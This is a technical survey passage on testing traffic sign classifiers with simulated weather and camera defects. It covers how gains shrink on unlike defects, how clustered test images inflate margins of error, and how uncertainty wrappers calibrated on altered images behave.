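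|---|---|---|
| None | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Mixtures of handwritten filters (AugMix) | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Generated weather, chosen at random | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Generated weather, hardest of 10 tries | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generated weather, found by a search for hard cases | 75.8% | 62.8% |

The generated weather helped most in the hardest tests. In level 2 snow, even a method trained without simulated weather reached 96.6 percent, and the best of the other methods reached 97.2. At level 5, the methods with generated weather also had a smaller calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy). In snow, this error was about 20 percent, compared with 30 to 32 percent for the other methods.

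Training on more severe weather did not always give better results. A network trained with the search method on level 2 rain scored 70.2 percent in level 5 rain, while the network trained on level 5 rain scored 62.8 percent. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the best training severity depends on the defect.

Each training run was repeated five times, and some of the differences could be due to chance. In level 5 snow, the results for random and searched weather were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.65). In level 5 rain, after training at level 2, the search method was ahead by 4.1 points (p = 0.016). These tests account for variation between training runs, but not for how the results would vary with a different set of signs.

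The generated weather imitates the CURE-TSR weather used in the test, whereas AugMix uses general-purpose filters without snow or rain. The table therefore compares networks trained on an imitation of the test defect with networks that weren't, so it can't show which method would do better with a defect that is new to all of them. Testing the snow-trained networks in rain and the rain-trained ones in snow would partly test this.

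### Gains that shrink on unlike defects

Training on one defect can help with another, but how much depends on how similar the two are, which a person may not be able to judge by eye. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on altered photographs of everyday objects in 16 categories. Networks trained on a particular distortion consistently outperformed people on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on noise that changes pixels by random amounts, even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to a person.

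Networks can also do better on a test defect after training on an alteration that has a different name but a similar effect. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on small photographs without any motion blur and then tested them on motion blur. Training with colour changes didn't help, but training with several shifted copies of a picture overlaid helped a great deal, because the overlaid copies look like blur. A tester who only removes "motion blur" from the training software would miss this overlap.

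Mintun and colleagues measured likeness with a neural network. They run a sample of photographs through it before and after an alteration, record the values in its last layer before the output, and average the change. This gives each alteration t a position f(t) in a space with many dimensions. The distance between a training method and a test defect c is then

d = min ‖ f(a) − mean f(c) ‖

where the minimum runs over many sampled training alterations a, and the mean over many samples of the defect. They use the closest training alteration instead of the average one because a few good examples are enough. When they mixed impulse noise and blur in the training data, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

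They then compared 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 standard defects, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The measure worked poorly for brightness, so it is not a reliable test of likeness for every defect.

To test how much published training methods depend on similarity between the training and test defects, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new defects and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. The table shows error rates for a selection of methods and each method's improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

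| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on unlike defects | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on unlike defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of simple changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

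The gains shrank for every augmentation method tested, though seven networks at most are too few to establish a general rule. The size of the drop varied widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new, dissimilar defects AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain and fell behind AutoAugment. Five robust networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new defects, which suggests that the new set wasn't simply harder.

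An average can also hide large differences between the new defects. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error rate by 31 points for one kind of regular noise, but by only about 2 points for a pattern called inverse sparkles.

Similarity between defects may explain one result on CURE-TSR. Temel and colleagues had no haze in their images from the game software, but adding those images to the training data raised accuracy in haze by an average of 2.2 percent. They point out that their haze effect includes smoothing and overexposure, which were in the training data as separate defects. However, the average gain for the other 11 defects, which were in the training data, was 2.0 percent, so the greater variety of images could explain the gain in haze just as well.

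Large pre-trained models make it even harder to tell which defects are new to the model. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of hundreds of millions of web images and easily found blur, noise and compression damage like those in ImageNet-C. Models trained on such a collection do well on ImageNet-C, but this may be because they saw similar defects in training.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to exist on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from thousands of tiny photographs or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C scored very differently on these. One large model averaged 57 percent accuracy on the six distortions, and 88 percent after further training on them. That training lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 99.8 to 99.2 percent.

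Web-trained models are not necessarily fragile. The best of the 58 models that Li and colleagues tested matched or beat the best human participants, even on distortions that were probably new to the models. But a carmaker that starts from a web-trained model can't claim that blur is new to it. The available alternatives, such as images made of bent strips, are so unlike anything seen on roads that testing on them reveals little about how the model would perform there.

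### Ways to hold defects back

A tester can keep a test partly unfamiliar to the classifier by training it without whole types of defect, a range of severities, or a way of drawing the defect.

*BIRD* (2025) follows a common design in which training and testing use different types of defect. It trains networks on the 15 main defects from ImageNet-C and tests their successors on four extra ones, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied the extra defects so that developers could check their work without using the real test. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 for this purpose, since speckle noise is much like the other kinds of noise. They propose dividing the defects into training, validation and test sets, as developers already do with photographs, and making sure the sets are unlike each other.

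With the nine defects that Groß and colleagues simulated on GTSRB, a tester could train nine classifiers, leaving out a different defect each time, and test each classifier on the defect left out. It would be safer to leave out related defects together, because training on steam on the lens probably teaches a classifier something about haze, and training on dirty signs something about dirty lenses. The drawbacks are that the tester would have to train many classifiers and that, with so few families of defects, each result would be based on very little evidence.

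*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) held back severities instead. It trained a generative model on CURE-TSR images at rain levels 0 and 2, used that model to train classifiers, and tested them on levels 3 to 5. These classifiers did better than ones trained conventionally on labelled images from levels 0 and 2. This design tests whether a classifier copes with heavier rain than it trained on, which is useful because the heaviest rain is also the rarest, but it doesn't test whether the classifier copes with anything other than rain.

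The unaltered GTSRB images also vary in brightness, which allows a similar test without simulation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divided images from the ten largest classes into dark and bright, and used a generative model to turn dark images into bright ones for training. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50 percent accuracy, and this method improved accuracy by 10 to 20 percent. The thesis describes the dark images as night photographs, but Stallkamp and colleagues recorded only during the day, so they must be underexposed or shaded daytime images.

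Testing on defects drawn by a method not used in training would address the problem with the 36 dirt pictures. A developer could train on one set of dirt pictures and test on another, or train on one program's rain and test on another's. A 2016 study cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich suggests that this matters, because training on one type of blur was not enough to cope with other types. If accuracy drops sharply on the second program's rain, the classifier has probably learned features specific to how the first program draws rain.

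A classifier can be tested on images it has never seen and still have trained on the same kinds of defect. In the 2017 competition described in *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018), the organisers split the CURE-TSD data 70 to 30 and barred participants from using the test part in development. If both parts contained the same 12 defects, as seems likely, the participants faced new scenes with familiar defects. Zhao and colleagues added blurred and noisy copies of images to their whole collection before splitting it. They kept each copy in the same part as its original, but both parts still contain the same kinds of blur and noise.

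Both kinds of test are informative, so it is clearest to report their results side by side. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives accuracy on the standard defects and on the dissimilar ones from Mintun and colleagues. It also compares its method with training on random noise that excludes the types of noise used in the test. For a traffic sign classifier, a useful report would give the accuracy on base images, on defects included in the training data and on defects left out of it, and would name the defects in each group.

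### When training should match the test

There is a good argument against holding simulated defects out of the training data. A carmaker knows that its cars will drive in rain. Leaving rain out of training would keep the test separate from the training data but produce a worse classifier. Machine learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same source, and including rain in both applies that assumption to the weather. Mintun and colleagues agree that training data should resemble known defects as closely as possible, but they criticize claims about unknown defects.

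The argument holds if the list of defects covers what the car will meet, the simulated defects resemble the real ones, and the test does not reuse the exact patterns from training. Groß and colleagues trained on the same nine defects that they tested on, so their 8.3 percent error rate is a matched score and covers only those nine. Atif et al. state that they assume the effects of camera failures are known at training time. That is reasonable for a greyscale picture caused by a missing colour filter, which always looks much the same, but less so for dirt, which varies more in appearance.

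Resemblance is the hardest of these conditions to check. Real rain may differ so much from simulated rain that a classifier trained on the simulation loses some of its gain on the road. A matched score can't reveal this, because the training and test images contain the same mistakes. For example, if the simulated streaks are always slightly too bright, the classifier can learn to ignore bright streaks, which raises its score without helping in real rain. An unmatched test is less exposed to this problem because the classifier never trained on the streaks and can't exploit their flaws, though they may still be harder or easier to handle than real rain.

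Suppose a classifier trained without haze reads 90 percent of hazy signs correctly. The developer will probably want to add haze to the training data before selling the car, and the 90 percent score won't apply to the retrained classifier. The score is still evidence about the training method, and suggests how classifiers trained that way might handle another defect that nobody thought of. To have such evidence about the finished classifier too, the developer has to keep at least one realistic defect out of training permanently, and accept that the classifier will be a little worse at handling it.

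## How much evidence many altered copies of few signs provide

In 2023, Groß and colleagues tested their classifier on 109,760 altered images, 280 for each of 392 signs (28 versions of 10 images), and it misread 7.89 percent of them. (The 8.3 percent error rate is for the series before shortening.) If every image were an independent test, the 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.0789 · 0.9211 / 109,760) ≈ 0.0016

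or ±0.16 percentage points. But the images show only 392 different signs, so the real margin is probably several times wider.

### Why 28 versions of a sign are not 28 tests

All 28 versions come from the same photographs. The software changes the rain, the dirt and the light, but not the lettering on the sign, the angle of the camera or the tree in the background. If unusual lettering confuses the classifier in one version, it will probably do so in many others, so a 29th version would add little information.

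Statisticians call such a group of observations a cluster and use a correlation, r, to measure how alike its members are. If r is 0, an error on one image of a sign doesn't change the chance of an error on the sign's other images, and if r is 1, the classifier gets either all of a sign's images right or all of them wrong. If r is 0.1, a classifier that has misclassified one image of a sign has a 17 percent chance of misclassifying another (0.0789 + 0.1 · 0.9211), instead of 7.9 percent.

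Clustering increases the variance of the measured error rate by a factor called the design effect. For m images per sign, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

The margin of error grows in proportion to the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give the same precision. With 280 images per sign and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 28.9, so the 109,760 images give the same precision as about 3,800 independent ones.

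| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 109,760 | ±0.16 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 29,000 | ±0.31 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 7,300 | ±0.62 |
| 0.1 | 28.9 | 3,800 | ±0.86 |
| 0.3 | 84.7 | 1,300 | ±1.47 |
| 1 | 280 | 392 | ±2.67 |

More copies can't solve this. For k signs, the effective sample size is

k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · r) = k / (r + (1 − r)/m)

As m grows, (1 − r)/m shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches k/r. With 392 signs and an r of 0.1, the limit is 3,920. Making ten times as many copies would bring the total to more than a million images but narrow the margin only from ±0.86 to ±0.85 points, whereas using ten times as many signs would narrow it to ±0.27.

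Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a similar problem, in which several texts come from the same person. With about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time and a correlation of about 0.11, a 95 percent confidence interval that ignored the clustering contained the true value only about 65 percent of the time. GTSRB also has 30 images per sign. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same effect in a language model's real score on DROP, a test that asks several questions about each passage of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the score's standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

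### Estimating the correlation

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, but a tester with the individual results can estimate r from them. The method in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also works for signs. The tester calculates the share of misread images for each sign, takes the variance of these shares across signs, and divides it by p(1 − p)/m, the variance expected if errors were independent. The result is the design effect, and subtracting 1 and dividing by m − 1 gives r. In the 2023 data, the signs' error rates would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points if errors were independent and about 8.7 points if r were 0.1, so a tester could easily tell the two cases apart.

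Published details about the winner of the 2011 competition allow a rough estimate of r for unaltered images. Its networks misclassified 68 of 12,630 images, about 15 of them pictures of the overexposed priority sign. Even if the other 53 errors were all on different signs, the design effect would be 3.9 and r would be 0.1. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on one sign, without which the same calculation gives an r of about zero.

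Using one r for all 280 images is also a simplification. Ten images of a sign in the same simulated weather should have more in common with each other than with images of it in different weather. Groß and colleagues found "strong dependencies" within a series, which they attribute to conditions that change slowly or not at all. After ten images, a majority vote was wrong 3.69 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.06 percent if errors had been independent and occurred at the average rate.

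A tester can allow for this by using two correlations, r₁ between images in the same series and r₂ between images of the same sign in different series. Each image has 9 others in its series and 270 others of its sign in different series, so the design effect becomes 1 + 9 · r₁ + 270 · r₂. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.05, the design effect is 19. The weaker correlation contributes 13.5 and the stronger one 4.5, because the weaker one applies to 30 times as many images.

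### Resampling whole signs

Testers can also calculate a margin of error without estimating r by using the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the test. For the 2023 data, a program would draw 392 signs at random from the 392 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some signs appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep all 280 images of every sign drawn and calculate the error rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the error rates form the interval. A program that drew single images instead would treat them as independent and return the misleading ±0.16 points.

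A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap first draws signs, then draws again from the images of each sign. Anglin compared this method with drawing only whole clusters, using 20 people with about 30 texts each. Intervals from drawing whole people contained the true value 91.7 percent of the time, while hierarchical intervals contained it 94.7 percent of the time. The difference should be small with 392 signs, but it matters for a rare class with only two or three test signs.

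The bootstrap fails if the classifier makes no errors, because every resampled test set is then also free of errors and the interval has no width. Anglin prevents this by adding an invented person with one correct and one incorrect result before resampling. The same method would work with an invented sign.

A test on altered images reuses defect patterns as well as signs. The error rate that Atif et al. measured for dirt depends on their 36 dirt pictures, however many signs they used. To find out how the rate might change with other dirt, a tester would have to resample the pictures too. Signs recorded on the same drive also share the light and the state of the camera. Without the signs' locations, a tester can't easily resample whole drives, so even intervals based on signs may be somewhat too narrow.

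### What a faultless test proves

Suppose a classifier reads every sign in a test correctly. If its true error rate per sign is p and the signs are independent, the chance of this happening with n signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An error rate is ruled out at 95 percent confidence if that chance is below 5 percent. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the number of faultless trials needed for confidence c:

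n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 0.5 percent takes 598 trials without an error. More generally, after n trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

GTSRB's official test set has about 421 signs, so a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 0.7 percent. A single misread sign would raise that bound to about 1.1 percent. Adding altered copies would not tighten these bounds, because the test set would still contain the same 421 or so signs.

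To show that a classifier misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000, a tester must run it on about 30,000 independent signs without an error. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists one failure in 10,000 uses as the limit for parts that act only on demand at the strictest of four international safety levels. A sign classifier backed up by a map or another sensor may not need to meet that limit on its own.

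Stallkamp and colleagues recorded 2,416 signs in about 10 hours, so collecting 30,000 would take only around 125 hours of driving on new roads. Testing a claim about one kind of sign takes far longer. If one sign in 50 is a stop sign, collecting 30,000 stop signs would take about 6,200 hours, and doing so in heavy rain would take many times that. Claims about whole vehicles are even harder to test. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same rule to fatal accidents and puts the human rate at no more than about one per 250 million kilometres. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle matches that rate takes about 750 million kilometres without a death.

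A classifier can make some errors and still meet its target if the test is large enough. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) set a target of missing fewer than 0.2 percent of stop signs, at 99.99 percent confidence. With 100,000 test images, the classifier must miss fewer than 149. Their calculation treats the images as independent, though they name autocorrelation (similarity between successive images) as a threat to such results. If the images came in sets of 30 per sign, with a correlation of 0.1 within each set, the limit would fall to about 100.

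A long run without failures can also be weaker evidence if the classifications are not independent. Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident an assessor can be, in the worst case, that a classifier's failure probability is below 1 percent. Confidence was highest when they assumed independence. With any doubt about that assumption, confidence at first rose with the number of faultless classifications, but eventually fell towards zero. A poor classifier can also produce a very long run without failures if conditions stay easy, such as during weeks of dry weather.

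### What the copies are good for

Altered copies are much better at showing how a condition affects the classifier, because each sign is compared with itself. Suppose a tester shows the classifier 400 signs, once in light haze and once in thick haze. It misreads 40 in light haze and 56 in thick haze, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the tester had used a separate group of 400 signs for each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be ±4.5 points, so thick haze might make no difference.

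Because the signs are the same, the tester can compare them one by one. Say 38 signs were misread both times, 18 only in thick haze and 2 only in light haze. The 38 signs that were hard in both conditions no longer add uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to ±2.2 points. Thick haze is now clearly worse. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

so the more the two conditions agree on which signs are hard, the greater the gain. A severity grid provides such pairs automatically. If each sign gets its own random settings, as in the 2023 test data, the pairs don't match exactly.

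Several copies of a sign in the same condition help too, because one random pattern of dirt may cover a digit and another may miss it. Miller analyses the same problem for language models that answer each question several times. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. For signs, the limit depends on how much they differ in their sensitivity to dirt.

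The same test set can have a small effective sample size for the overall error rate and a larger one for the effect of haze. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows from a collection of documents provided as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but about 621 for the 95th percentile.

Pairing also helps when comparing two classifiers on the same images, but clustering still matters. Stallkamp and colleagues calculated a p of 0.014 for the winning networks against the best human reader, assuming independent images. A design effect of 1.6 would raise p above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. With 30 images per sign, a correlation (r) of only 0.02 between the differences for images of the same sign would be enough to produce that effect, so it is not certain that the networks would also beat this reader on a new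 set of signs.

### An error that more signs cannot reduce

All these margins describe sampling error, which arises because a test includes some signs and not others. They don't include error from unrealistic simulation. If the simulated rain is too easy to see through, the classifier will do better on every sign than it would in real rain. Testing more signs will make the estimated error rate more precise but won't correct this bias.

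Suppose the true error rate on the road is 2 points higher than in the simulation. With 392 signs and an r of 0.1, the standard error from sampling is 0.44 points, and the typical total error is √(2² + 0.44²) = 2.05 points. Ten times as many signs would reduce the total error only to 2.00 points. The 95 percent interval of ±0.86 points would almost never contain the true rate, and the narrower interval from more signs would contain it even less often.

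Unrepresentative base photographs cause the same kind of error. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that larger image collections don't help unless they are drawn at random from the images the classifier will be used on, and they conclude that there is little statistical basis for relying on test sets at all. This conclusion is too strong for traffic signs. They accept that all the X-rays taken at a hospital in one year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A carmaker could similarly record every sign that a random selection of its cars passes. GTSRB is not such a sample, because its images come from 10 hours of daytime driving.

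A tester who knows the size of a systematic error can allow for it in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues do this for wrong labels by assuming the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed stop sign. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, this uses up half of the 0.2 percent target, and the classifier must have fewer than 64 misses in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149. A tester could make a similar deduction for unrealistic rain, but would first need to know how much more often the classifier fails in real rain than in simulated rain. Measuring that difference requires photographs of signs in real rain.

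## Runtime uncertainty estimates calibrated on altered images

The classifier that Groß and colleagues tested in 2023 misread 7.89 percent of the altered images. A car needs an error probability for each reading, not just this average, because a reading on a clear day is almost certainly right, while one through a steamed-up lens may be barely better than a guess. Groß and colleagues calibrated these probabilities on images with simulated defects, so any flaw in the simulation carries over to the probabilities.

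### What a car can do with a doubtful reading

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes an "uncertainty supervisor", a program that replaces a value with a safe default when the value's uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. In the paper's example, a vehicle follows another closely and estimates how much grip the one in front has. If the estimate is too low, the follower underestimates how hard the leader can brake and keeps too short a distance. The default is therefore the highest grip the leader could have.

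Traffic signs don't always have such a safe default. When a speed limit reading is doubtful, the car could assume the lowest plausible limit for that road, but driving very slowly on a motorway is also dangerous.

The limit on uncertainty can also depend on the situation, since a collision at walking pace does less harm than one at high speed. Groß, Adler and colleagues note that ISO 26262 doesn't let developers divide situations so finely that the safety requirements drop inappropriately. If a decision depends on several uncertain values, each is allowed only part of the permitted uncertainty, so the car falls back on defaults more often.

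An uncertainty estimate that is too high makes the car needlessly cautious, and one that is too low lets it act on a wrong classification. The classifier's softmax score is a poor estimate because, as Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues point out in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), it comes from the same training on the same data as the classification and so has the same biases.

### A decision tree around a closed box

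Kläs and Sembach (2019), of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, proposed getting the estimate from a separate program, the uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper uses only the classifier's answers and information about the situation, such as the GPS position or a rain sensor reading, so it works with any classifier. The institute's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes applying the wrapper to an existing component from the automotive engineering firm IAV, but gives no results.

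*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* (Kläs and Jöckel) gives an example in which the classifier reads "speed limit 50" in three situations. In dry weather in Mannheim, the wrapper puts the probability of error below 0.2 percent. With 7 millimetres of rain per hour in the same place, the bound rises to 1.7 percent. In New York it is 100 percent even in dry weather, because the city lies outside the area for which the developers built the classifier. A reading with a bound of 100 percent may still be right, but the wrapper gives no assurance that it is.

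Quality factors are conditions, such as rain, that make a reading more or less reliable. To build the wrapper, the developer runs the classifier on training images and records each image's quality factors and whether the classifier's answer was right. An algorithm then looks for the yes-or-no question, such as whether more than 5 millimetres of rain fell per hour, that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It splits the images accordingly and repeats the search within each group. The result is a decision tree whose leaves are the final groups. Groß and colleagues allowed up to eight questions in a row, which gives at most 256 leaves.

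The developer then runs calibration images, which were not used to grow the tree, through it and counts the classifier's errors in each leaf. Suppose 2,000 images reach a leaf and the classifier misclassifies 40 of them, or 2 percent. The true error rate could be higher, so the wrapper reports an upper bound, which is about 3.2 percent at 99.9 percent confidence if the images are independent. Leaves with fewer images get looser bounds. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf, and 200 images with no errors still give a bound of 3.4 percent.

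An engineer can read the finished tree and check whether its questions make sense, but the estimate jumps at each boundary. In an example from *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, the estimate can change considerably when a pedestrian's distance goes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. The study tested five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but they are harder to interpret and take longer to run.

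### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures how good such estimates are. For each reading, u is the stated uncertainty, and y is 1 if the reading was wrong and 0 if it was right. The score is the average squared difference, and lower is better:

BS = (1/N) · Σ (u − y)²

Suppose a wrapper states an uncertainty of 5 percent for 80 readings in dry weather, of which 4 are wrong, and 20 percent for 20 readings in rain, of which 6 are wrong. The squared differences add up to 3.80 for the dry readings and 4.40 for the rainy ones, so the score is 8.20/100 = 0.082. It consists of three parts:

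BS = variance − resolution + unreliability

- Variance depends only on the overall error rate p. Here 10 of 100 readings are wrong, so p(1 − p) = 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.090.
- Resolution measures how well the wrapper separates safe readings from risky ones, by comparing each group's error rate with the overall rate: 0.8 · (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.2 · (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.010.
- Unreliability compares the stated uncertainty with the actual error rate in each group. The dry group matches exactly, and the rainy one contributes 0.2 · (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.002.

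A wrapper that gave an uncertainty of 10 percent for every reading would have no unreliability and would score 0.090, but the car couldn't use it to pick out the doubtful readings. Groß and colleagues also report overconfidence, the part of unreliability that comes from understated uncertainty. In this example, overconfidence accounts for all 0.002 of the unreliability, because the wrapper gave the rainy readings an uncertainty of 20 percent and 30 percent of them were wrong.

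### Ten images of the same sign

Groß and colleagues combined the classifier's predictions for successive images of a sign by majority vote, with the latest prediction deciding ties. Voting makes no difference for the first two images, because two predictions either agree or tie. Averaged over all ten images, voting reduced the error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 percent, and at the tenth image the error rate with voting was 3.69 percent. Part of the decrease towards the end occurs because the sign appears larger as the car approaches, which makes each image easier to classify.

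The car now needs an uncertainty estimate for the voted answer. One simple method multiplies the uncertainties of the individual images. Three images with an uncertainty of 10 percent each would give 0.1 percent, and ten such images would give one in ten billion. This is correct only if the errors are independent, which errors on images of the same sign are not. Other methods take either the lowest or the highest uncertainty so far. With the highest, one poor image taken from far away keeps the estimate high for the rest of the approach to the sign.

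Groß and colleagues proposed growing a second tree with four additional factors: the share of answers so far that agree with the vote, the number of images, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the answers that agree with the vote. The table compares the methods on the voted answers.

| Uncertainty of the voted answer | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
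| From the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Highest so far | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest so far | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Second tree | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties gave badly overconfident estimates. An overconfidence of 0.0056 means that they typically understated the uncertainty by about 7.5 percentage points (root mean square), which is more than the voted answers' entire error rate of 5.57 percent. Yet the product has a better Brier score than the cautious method of taking the highest value, so a developer who looked only at the Brier score would pick the more dangerous method.

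Without voting, the original wrapper scored 0.0661 on single images. Voting alone lowered this to 0.0498, and the second tree lowered it to 0.0356. The second tree was also much better at telling readings apart, with a resolution of 34 percent of the variance, compared with 10 percent for the original wrapper on single images.

Groß and colleagues report that the second tree's lowest guaranteed uncertainty, at 99.9 percent confidence, was 0.72 percent and applied to 65.9 percent of the cases. The original wrapper's lowest value was more than twice as high and applied to roughly half as many cases.

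### How many signs stand behind the 0.72 percent

That guarantee depends on the number of independent observations behind it. The study doesn't examine this, but its published figures allow a rough check. The shortened calibration set has 109,760 images of 392 signs. If a single leaf holds 65.9 percent of the images, it contains about 72,000. A bound of 0.72 percent would then mean that the classifier and vote got about 0.63 percent of those wrong.

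Now suppose instead that each sign counts as one observation, and that there wasn't a single failure among the 392. The upper bound p at 99.9 percent confidence then follows from

(1 − p)³⁹² = 0.001, so p ≈ 1.7 percent

which is more than twice the reported bound. A bound of 0.72 percent would take 956 signs without a failure. With 392, the confidence in that bound would be only about 94 percent.

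This calculation assumes that the answers for a sign are either all correct or all wrong, which is too pessimistic, since different simulated weather produces different answers. But treating every image as independent is too optimistic, especially for voted answers, because the votes after nine and ten images share nine images. The next table shows the bound under different assumptions.

| What counts as one observation | Observations in the leaf | Failures | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
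|---|---|---|---|
| Each image | 72,000 | 0.63% | 0.72% |
| Each altered series of ten images | 7,200 | 0.63% | about 1.0% |
| Each sign | 392 | none | 1.7% |
| Each sign | 392 | 0.63% | about 3% |

The calculation in the second row treats the 28 altered series of one sign as independent, which lowers the bound. The true bound is probably above 1 percent.

The 0.72 percent could still be right as an estimate. On the test set, which shows 392 other signs, the second tree had no measurable overconfidence, so the actual error rates did not exceed the stated ones. But the claim of 99.9 percent confidence, which is a carmaker's reason to use a wrapper, is doubtful.

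The wrapper's developers ran into the same problem on unaltered data. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, wrapped small neural networks that identify cell types in blood. They calibrated the wrappers on 2.3 million cells from only 33 blood samples. They then used the estimates for single cells to calculate a range for the share of each cell type in a sample, at 99 percent confidence. The range usually contained the true share, but in some samples it was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that this may be because cells from the same sample are not independent, and say that collecting enough samples to avoid the problem would be unrealistic. Collecting enough samples is easier for traffic signs, because a car passes hundreds of them a day.

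### Where a car gets the quality factors

The 2023 study takes the quality factors from the stored simulation settings, but a real car has to measure them. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* mentions detecting rain with a rain sensor or with a neural network trained to recognise it in the image. The time and the car's position indicate how dark it is, and the car's speed gives some idea of motion blur. No ordinary sensor measures steam on the camera lens or dirt on the sign, so a program would have to recognise them in the same degraded image that the classifier receives.

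Errors in measuring image conditions make the classifier's error rates under good and bad conditions appear closer together than they are. Suppose 10 percent of images come through a dirty lens, and the classifier misclassifies 20 percent of these and 2 percent of the others. A dirt detector flags 70 percent of the dirty images and 5 percent of the clean ones. The classifier's error rate is then 13 percent among flagged images, instead of 20 percent, and 2.6 percent among the rest, instead of 2 percent.

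The developer should calibrate the wrapper with the detector's output, including its errors, because the car will have the same kind of readings. The bounds then remain correct but become less useful. If the developer instead calibrates it with the exact values from the simulation and then installs the detector in the car, the wrapper will output 2 percent where the true value is 2.6 percent. Even calibrating with the detector's output may not be enough, because a detector trained on simulated dirt may miss more real dirt than simulated dirt.

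The factors that helped most in the second tree need no sensor. When Groß and colleagues added only the share of agreeing answers to the quality factors, the Brier score fell from 0.0498 to 0.0370, about nine tenths of the improvement from adding all four factors. A car can count agreeing answers in any weather, but it is unknown how much they would help without precise values for rain and dirt.

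### Does realism carry the results over to natural images?

Groß and colleagues believe that their results on voting also hold for natural data. They give two reasons, the "high degree of realism" of the simulated defects and improvements of similar size in earlier publications. The first is a judgement that the study doesn't test. The two publications they cite for the second combine several neural networks and several kinds of sensor. Different sensors can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but a dirty lens affects all ten images from the same camera.

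Later evidence supports them on this point, however. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, tested classifiers on 30,000 natural traffic signs from several European countries, each in a sequence of 11 frames. They averaged a network's scores over the frames instead of taking a vote. The error rate fell from 5.15 percent for a random frame to 2.66 percent for the whole sequence, a reduction of 48 percent. The reduction was similar in the study with altered images, although the data were very different. There, the error rate after ten images was 53 percent lower than the average for single images.

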